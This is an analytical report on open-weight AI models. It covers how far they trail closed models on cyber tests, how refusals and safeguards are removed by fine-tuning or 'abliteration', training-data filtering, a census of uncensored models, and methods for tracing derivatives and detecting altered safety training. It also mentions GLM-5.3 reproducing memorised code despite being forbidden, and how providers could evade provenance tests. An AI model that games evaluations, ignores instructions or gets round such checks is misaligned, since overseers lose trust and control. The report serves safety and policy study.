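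| Tester | Open models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All domains | about 8 months |
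| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |

The results in the table conflict less than they seem to, because the rows measure different things. Some of the spread comes from the subject tested. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. K3, by contrast, came close to the leading closed models on Moonshot's own general benchmarks but was far behind them at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If closed services block requests for exploits, their outputs will contain few exploits to train on. The joint assessment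 did not test this idea.

The lag also tends to grow with the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven on the network attack. Clark takes this as a sign that open models can look strong and still lack some of the general ability of closed ones. AISI is more cautious, since it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It adds that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results do not show which.

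Some models have already seen the test material in training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it to spot or confirm the changes. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the knowledge is in the weights. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code as well, so the problem inflates scores for both open and closed models. It distorts the measured lag between them only where it inflates one group's scores more than the other's.

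Measured capability also depends on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. Lyptus Research measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, in human working time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. Even the answer format can affect scores. CAISI used a special format from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. AISI did not search for the best settings for the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. If testers know a closed model well and run an unfamiliar open one with default settings, they will overestimate the open model's lag.

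Even if benchmark scores were perfectly accurate, researchers could convert them into months in several ways. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. The same number of points can therefore stand for different lengths of time, depending on which closed models a researcher uses to measure the pace of progress. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* also describes a bias that makes the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result, and closed models have more chances to get one because benchmark operators usually test more closed models than open ones.

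### When the frontier jumps

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. AISI says this model and GPT-5.5 represent some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. On an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

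If closed models suddenly improve, a lag measured beforehand is little help in predicting when open models will catch up. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open model. The forward-looking lag is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The two lags are equal if progress is steady.

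Suppose that closed models gain one point of ability a month and open models follow five months behind. In month 10, the closed frontier jumps from 10 points to 17. Open models are then at 5 points, a level that closed models reached in month 5, so the backward-looking lag is still five months. If open models keep gaining one point a month, the measured lag starts to grow only after month 15, and they match the jump in month 22, a year after it happened. But if their developers find out how the jump was made, open models might match it by month 15 or earlier, even though the lag measured in month 10 would be the same.

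AISI's July result is of this kind. It compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February 2026 and earlier, before the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI says it does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. If AISI's lag of four to seven months still held, open models would repeat the April 2026 jump between August and November 2026. If they instead had to make up the extra seven months at their old pace, they would get there between March and June 2027. A hospital that has to replace vulnerable equipment would plan very differently for these two timelines.

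### GLM-5.3 and the tests of autumn 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. TechNode (2026) reported that Z.ai used the same base model for both and attributed GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. In Z.ai's own tests with ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

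Outside testers confirmed a large improvement in GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent software engineering test on which GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

Testers disagree on how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open releases are risky, but they know Mythos Preview better than outsiders can. If they are right, open models reached similar capabilities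 less than five months after Mythos Preview.

Other results suggest that open models take longer to catch up with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored on Epoch AI's cyber index where closed models had stood 6–7 months earlier. If he counts back from GLM-5.3's release, closed models were at that level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec writes that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

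These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but less often or on easier targets. Fasano and colleagues describe a type of ability, whereas Barry's index averages over many tests. Defenders may have reason to worry if a model has the ability at all, since an attacker needs only one working exploit.

Testing also takes time, during which people can download the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the launch for further safety evaluation. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had taken a similar amount of time. AISI and CAISI were quicker with Kimi K3, publishing their first results on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights.

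## How modification after release changes capability

A capability test measures a model as its developer released it. People who download the model can train it further, connect it to better software or give it more time to work, and it may then do things that the original could not or would not do. Testers who want to know how capable a released model could become therefore have to modify it themselves. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 and found that training for misuse raised the model's biology scores considerably but barely improved its hacking. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Filtering is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, but in experiments with small models, undoing it cost less than $100 in computing.

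### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the answer in its weights, and someone who removes the refusal gets access to it. Teaching the model a new ability usually takes more data and skill than removing a refusal.

When a modified model scores higher on a test, it may have become more capable, or it may only have stopped refusing to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, includes a biology test with long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts.

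Refusals are easy to remove. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% with no loss of general ability. Casper and colleagues report that independent attackers have consistently needed no more than several hundred fine-tuning steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) to undo safeguards added after the main training run, even those designed to resist tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), an analysis of why such defences weaken as training continues, points out that an attacker needs a model that both complies and remains competent. A defence could therefore also work by making the model useless once someone tampers with it.

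People can raise a model's capability without changing its weights. Better agent software helps it keep track of a long task and divide up the work. More computation per answer can also help, as Lyptus Research found with GPT-5.3-Codex. But when OpenAI had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same questions on two biology tests and took the most common answer to each, scores did not improve. Voting probably cannot supply a fact that most of the copies lack, whereas an agent with more time can see that an attempt failed and try again.

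Repeated attempts are another way to use computation. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of open-source code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably expose the attack.

Merging and quantisation have less predictable effects. A merged model may combine its parents' skills, but it may also stop refusing requests that one of them refused. A quantised model usually loses some accuracy. Casper and colleagues list both methods among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, and note that researchers have done little to test them on models built to resist tampering.

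### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could further train a released one. They trained the model using the same system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

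The comparison model was OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version that does not refuse for the biology comparison. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

For biology, gpt-oss was trained to search the web while it reasoned and was given specialist material to practise on. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

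Training gpt-oss on 264 practice puzzles made almost no difference to its cybersecurity performance. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web access helped in only 4% of attempts. The model failed mostly as an agent, because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working.

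OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Developers releasing later, stronger models cannot rely on the 2025 finding that extra training adds little cyber capability. If weak general skills as an agent held gpt-oss back, the same training might achieve much more with a model that is already a competent agent. Open-weight models have become much better agents, and Kimi K3 has completed AISI's simulated network attack. Amazon (2026) reports that on the coding test DeepSWE, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Amazon's own new open-weight model, Ergo, scored 74.2, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 71. On Amazon's own unpublished coding tasks, however, the closed models were still well ahead, with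 Opus 5.5 scoring 85.3 and Ergo 65.4.

The study also falls short of a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their agent software was simple and that their training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Such an experiment estimates a model's maximum capability much better than testing the model as released, but it still gives only a lower bound, because someone with better data or a better method may get further.

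### What a release adds

OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would give people anything they did not already have. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Defenders of open release often argue similarly that the danger of a modified model matters less than its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with other models, a search engine or a textbook.

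OpenAI compared its maliciously trained version of gpt-oss with other open models that had not been given the same training. It therefore probably underestimated what people could already get from those models and overestimated what the modified gpt-oss would add.

Marginal risk alone is a weak test for a series of releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the best one before it. A regulator who looked only at the increase would allow all ten, but the last would score twenty points higher than the best model before the series began. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

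How much risk an open-weight model adds also depends on what it is compared with. A closed model may be able to do everything a new open-weight one can, but its operator can intervene. Casper and colleagues, who favour more research on safeguards, accept that nobody yet knows how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Fine-tuning can easily restore knowledge that a model has learned to hide, so developers might do better never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter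 removed 8 to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly wore away the added safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm.

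The defence failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood the abstracts and fine-tuning together. An agent with a search tool can find such abstracts, so a filtered model could get much of the information it lacks once someone connects it to the web.

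O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, the person could have used the tool without the model. This is true of a single fact but less clear for a long project, where someone has to know what to look for and which results to trust. Human experts search their own field better than laypeople do. Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.

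Two studies from 2026 found that filtering training data has a stronger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model still matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse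 at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins.

| Study | Models | Material removed | Effort to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Documents on dangerous biology | Up to 10,000 steps; under $100 of computing, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate |
| Rathi and Radford | Language, up to 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | 13 times as much text as it took to undo a leading "unlearning" method |
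| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, up to 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model |

The low prices in the table leave out the cost of finding the right data, which matters little for viral proteins, since the sequences are public, but might matter a great deal for weapons. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of fairly harmless biology texts that had cost more than $200,000 to produce, together with its test questions, and they expect that dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

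It is uncertain whether filtering would hold up better in a frontier model. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more money and a larger share of the original training data as models grew, and they think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, that share fell as models grew. The largest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, while Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to *Ergo*, an entry in TrustList's software directory. Either trend would therefore have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to apply to a model like Ergo.

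The filter also has to be thorough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without this reduction. In cybersecurity, filtering may not be practical because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### What developers publish

Casper and colleagues checked how many developers report work of this kind. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and read the technical report for each one's most downloaded model family. These families were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with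 a test of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

A developer may have run such tests without publishing them, and the survey covers models released up to October 2025. Even so, outsiders who wanted a worst-case estimate for nine of these ten families had to make their own. The UK AI Security Institute calls testing under malicious fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls for developers to test how well their models resist "abliteration", which suppresses the internal activity behind refusals. It notes that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no duty to publish the results.

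### Testing thousands of derivatives

Testing every derivative separately would cost far too much. Ten runs of AISI's network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $460. At that price, testing the 200 or so Qwen derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face each day would cost about $92,000 for this one task. Most of them are small and would be cheaper to run, but a tampering test would also require fine-tuning each one more than once, because attacks differ in their data, training method and length, and a safeguard that survives one may fail against another. Casper and colleagues observe that nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely skip.

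Testing a sample would take less work, but a purely random sample would miss rare cases. If one derivative in 1,000 has a dangerous ability, a tester must draw about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the tester can identify a group in which one in 20 is dangerous, 59 draws from that group are enough. A workable scheme would therefore divide the catalogue by the strength of the original model, the kind of change and the number of downloads, and test most heavily the derivatives that combine a strong original with a worrying change. It would need quick screening tests to decide which models should get more demanding ones, and a random draw from the remainder to measure how much the screening misses. It would also require knowing each model's parent.

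Samples of public uploads miss the models that people keep private. The best available evidence about those is a worst-case test of the original model, like OpenAI's. If a well-funded team cannot train a dangerous ability into a model, a hobbyist with the same weights is unlikely to do so soon. But the result becomes outdated as agent software improves and as new models appear that people can merge with the old one or use to generate training data for it. Someone would therefore have to repeat the test for as long as people use the model.

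## Tracing copies and modified versions

When testers find a dangerous ability or a fault in a model, they need to know which other models inherited it. Some derivatives are easy to find because their makers advertise what they changed. A keyword search of Hugging Face found more than 12,000 repositories connected with removing safeguards, most of them compressed copies of somebody else's work. To identify unlabelled derivatives, researchers have built tests that compare models' weights or answers. The best tests recognise nearly all ordinary derivatives, but comparing weights cannot reveal that one model learned from another's output. Researchers also have not tried most of the tests against people who are trying to hide where a model came from.

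### A census of models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a search covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

Of the 12,360 remaining repositories, 3,471 held originals, meaning models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. The rest held merged models (547) or datasets (178).

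At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. Production of compressed copies was more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of them. The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after November 2025, when a tool that automates the work appeared.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications built on such models or recommending them. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious class covers tools for hacking and fraud, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so it isn't limited to crime. The count is of published applications, some of which may have no users.

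A keyword search finds only models whose makers say what they did. The search also left out ModelScope and private repositories. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The census counts repositories, so one set of weights uploaded to three repositories in different formats counts three times.

10a Labs also did not run the models, so its census does not show how capable they are or how readily they comply with harmful requests. Their size suggests that most are far from the frontier, since 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A separate 2025 survey by Sokhansanj found that modified models complied with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals, according to Messenger's *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026).

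### Why the copies outlast the original

A compressed copy contains all the weights it needs, so it keeps working after a hub deletes the repository it came from. Originals in the census had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies in other people's accounts.

Application developers often don't use the original repository. In the GitHub sample, 43% of applications referred to one registry of ready-to-run models, while 14% referred to direct downloads from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that action against a few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against producers. That is probably true in the short run, but compressing a model takes few resources, so others could take over the work. One of the three busiest accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says further copies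 of those still circulate.

To remove a model, a hub first has to find its copies. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files have identical hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file. But quantising a model or converting it to another format changes the hash. Tags naming a model's parent, the model it was derived from, are voluntary, and *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their parents. Other methods try to identify a model's parent from the model itself or from records of its training.

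| Method | What the tester needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A mark the developer added before release, and the suspect's weights or answers | Heavy modification, distillation |
| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | Distillation, some kinds of disguise |
| Family tree | The weights of every model in the group | Models with several parents |
| Comparison of answers | Access to the original, and answers from the suspect | Heavy retraining, a provider who alters the answers |
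| Scanner for altered safety training | The suspect's weights, ideally also those of a clean version | Changes that leave the model's internal patterns intact |
| Proof of training | The developer's cooperation | High cost, developers who offer no proof |

### Watermarks

A watermark is a mark that a developer puts in a model to recognise it later. Some watermarking software marks text as the model writes it, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch that software off, so the mark has to be in the weights. Heron's developer could train the model to answer a secret nonsense question with a particular phrase, then ask any service suspected of running Heron that question. The developer could also add a faint pattern of noise to the weights and look for that pattern in suspect files.

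An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce the phrase, so a match is strong evidence. But a developer who proves the match by publishing the question that elicits it also lets others train the response away. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications such as quantisation, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks for attributing content undetectable. Some marks in the weights are hard to remove but still fail after distillation or several changes combined. Researchers have no standard test of durability, so there is no general accuracy figure.

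Watermarks also cannot help trace the millions of models already published without them. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports from ten leading developers and found no mention of any provenance measure.

### Comparing weights

Developers don't need to prepare a model for weight comparisons, because training leaves a usable trace. A model's weights start as random numbers, so the order of the thousands of internal units in each layer is arbitrary, and fine-tuning normally leaves that order unchanged. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order to test whether two models share an ancestor.

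Their program matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit usually matches the unit in the same position, whereas matches between unrelated models come out in random order. The program measures how closely the matches follow the original order and converts the result into a p-value, the probability that matches between unrelated models would follow that order at least as closely by chance. The p-value is exact as long as the training method treats all units alike, which standard methods do.

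Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One derivative had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

Someone who deliberately rearranges a model's internals can fool this test without changing how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that matches the units twice, each time using a different internal signal, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Such a rearrangement should alter both signals in the same way. The second version still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models of different architectures. For example, it identified the layers that Meta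 had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It has no mathematical guarantee against false matches, but it behaved correctly on all 141 unrelated pairs.

Neither version can detect distillation. A distilled model learns from another model's answers but starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) likewise separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled models without error in tests on small networks. This distinction helps settle who copied whose file, but it also means that comparing weights would not reveal that Thinking Machines had trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5.

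Merging is less of an obstacle to tracing than it used to be. The weights of a merged model are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights. If the parents have the values 0.2 and 0.6 at one position and the merged model has 0.3, the mixture must be three parts of the first parent to one of the second, since 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, fit such a mixture to about half a million sampled positions and recovered one published recipe to within 0.011. The method works only if the parents are among the candidates, and further training makes the result less clear. On their scale, a pure merge scores near 1, a merge fine-tuned afterwards about 0.4, and a model that is not a merge about 0.25.

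### Family trees and two trillion pairs

Horwitz and colleagues use two patterns in models' weights to rebuild a whole family tree, including which of two related models came first. The more rounds of fine-tuning lie between two models, the further apart their weights are, so the closest pairs are probably parent and child. Extreme weights indicate which is the parent, because they become more common during broad, general training and rarer during specialised fine-tuning. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

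They tested this on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers that they had trained themselves. In collections of 105 models from five families, the method correctly identified 83% to 100% of the links, including their direction. Accuracy was lowest when a collection mixed different kinds of fine-tuning. Quantising half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method misplaced one link.

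To tell parent from child using extreme weights, the tester has to know whether each model had general or specialised training, because the rule reverses between them. *Witness Overlap* (2026) instead uses a third model from the same family. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to change a parent's weights in unrelated directions, so the parent's differences from two of its children have little in common. A child's differences from its parent and from its sibling overlap more, because both include the changes made by that child's own training. A family tree also allows only one parent per model, so it can't represent merged models.

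Scale is the larger problem. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two million models form

2,000,000 × 1,999,999 / 2 ≈ 2 trillion pairs.

Comparing every pair of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face would take about 63 years at a thousand comparisons a second. Each new upload would add two million comparisons, and the site receives thousands of uploads a day.

A monitor can avoid comparing every pair of models by comparing each model only with a short list of well-known originals. Bin Adil and Aamir keep a list of 37, which would reduce the comparisons needed for two million models from two trillion to 74 million. Their program reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes per model. At that speed, a hundred simultaneous connections could sample two million models in about four weeks. This would show which family each model belongs to,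 but not the order in which models within a family were copied.

### Tests that need only a model's answers

If someone modifies Heron and offers it only through a website, outsiders cannot inspect the weights, but they can still send it prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible parent the same short random prompts and count how often both continue with the same token. They repeat this with unrelated "control" models to see how much agreement is normal.

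Suppose the suspect agrees with Heron on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with no control model on more than 40%. Chance variation in that difference is only about two percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is strong evidence of a link. The test requires a significant gap over every control model and uses a stricter threshold when there are more controls, because each added comparison raises the chance of a false positive. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the true links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were correct.

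Two models can give similar answers even if neither is derived from the other. Two medical models, for example, may agree because their developers trained them on the same textbooks. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

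Shared mistakes are better evidence that one model derives from another. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions on which the original model firmly gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose. On 40 such questions for one Qwen model, a fine-tuned version gave the same answer as the original 39 times, and an unrelated model did so 10 times. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. It requires the original model's internal probabilities but only ordinary text from the model being checked.

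Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of a model's training data to test whether another model derives from it. Models retain recent examples slightly better than early ones, and derivatives inherit this pattern. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would match the pattern only by chance, so the test gives exact p-values. For all but six of more than 40 derivatives, the p-value was at most one in a hundred million. The three that the test most clearly missed had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also found that one widely studied model had been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

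The test requires a record of the order of the training data, which most developers keep private. A developer can run the test itself, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. One version of the test uses only published text, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts produce. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat part of the training.

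Accuracy falls quickly with less information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by a single token of output and assigned 59.5% of 163 models to the right family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) rebuilds whole family trees without access to the models' weights, but it needs the probabilities each model gives to chosen texts, which many services do not reveal.

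Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that the provider is not trying to evade their tests. A provider that recognised the test questions could answer them with a different model.

### How a small error rate swamps a rare match

A false-positive rate of 1% may be good enough for checking a single suspected model, but it is far too high for a search. Suppose that 2,000 of two million models descend from Heron and that a monitor checks all of them with a test as accurate as Stemma. The test finds 87.8% of the descendants, or 1,756. It also flags 1% of the 1,998,000 unrelated models, or 19,980, so only 8% of the flagged models descend from Heron.

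In general, if a fraction π of the models are true descendants, t is the share of them that the test finds and f is its false-positive rate, then

share of flagged models that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

As true matches become rarer, the second term in the denominator increasingly dominates. The 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues measured would not hold in a search like this one, because derivatives were common in their collections, making up 383 of the 531 models in the larger one.

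A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first. With the same accuracy, it would keep 1,542 of the true descendants and about 200 of the false matches, so 89% of the remaining matches would be correct. But if both tests compare answers, similar training data may cause the same false matches in each. It is better to screen models by their answers and then compare weights where these are public. The exact p-values of Zhu and colleagues allow a much stricter threshold. At one in a hundred million, comparing one model with two million others would produce an expected 0.02 false matches. Comparing all two trillion pairs at that threshold would still produce about 20,000.

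Small benchmarks cannot establish error rates this low. The program by Bin Adil and Aamir made no false matches in 107 comparisons, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. They regard a false accusation as the worst error such a program can make, so theirs names no parent when the evidence is weak. It also prints each score beside the scores of unrelated pairs. They illustrate the need for this with a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied any derivation. The score was hard to interpret until people learned that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

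### Scanning for altered safety training

A monitor who knows a model's parent may still not know whether someone has removed the model's safeguards. Messenger built a scanner that looks for the effects of safety training inside the model. It feeds in 16 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, and records the model's internal activity. Safety training usually makes the two kinds of request produce clearly different activity. The scanner passes a model if the two groups are more than 3.5 standard deviations apart. A second check compares the model's pattern with a clean version's, if the tester has one. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre chip.

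The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%) when Messenger set the thresholds for each model using only the other 13. With so few models, the true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. The individual scores are also imprecise, and 62% had a margin of error that crossed the pass mark.

Two of the four errors were arguably faults in the labels. The scanner rated those models as less safe than their labels indicated, and both complied with more than 90% of harmful requests. The other two errors were more serious, because the scanner passed models that complied with 97% and 100% of harmful requests. Comparison with a clean version caught one of these models but missed the other, whose makers had changed its behaviour without altering the internal pattern.

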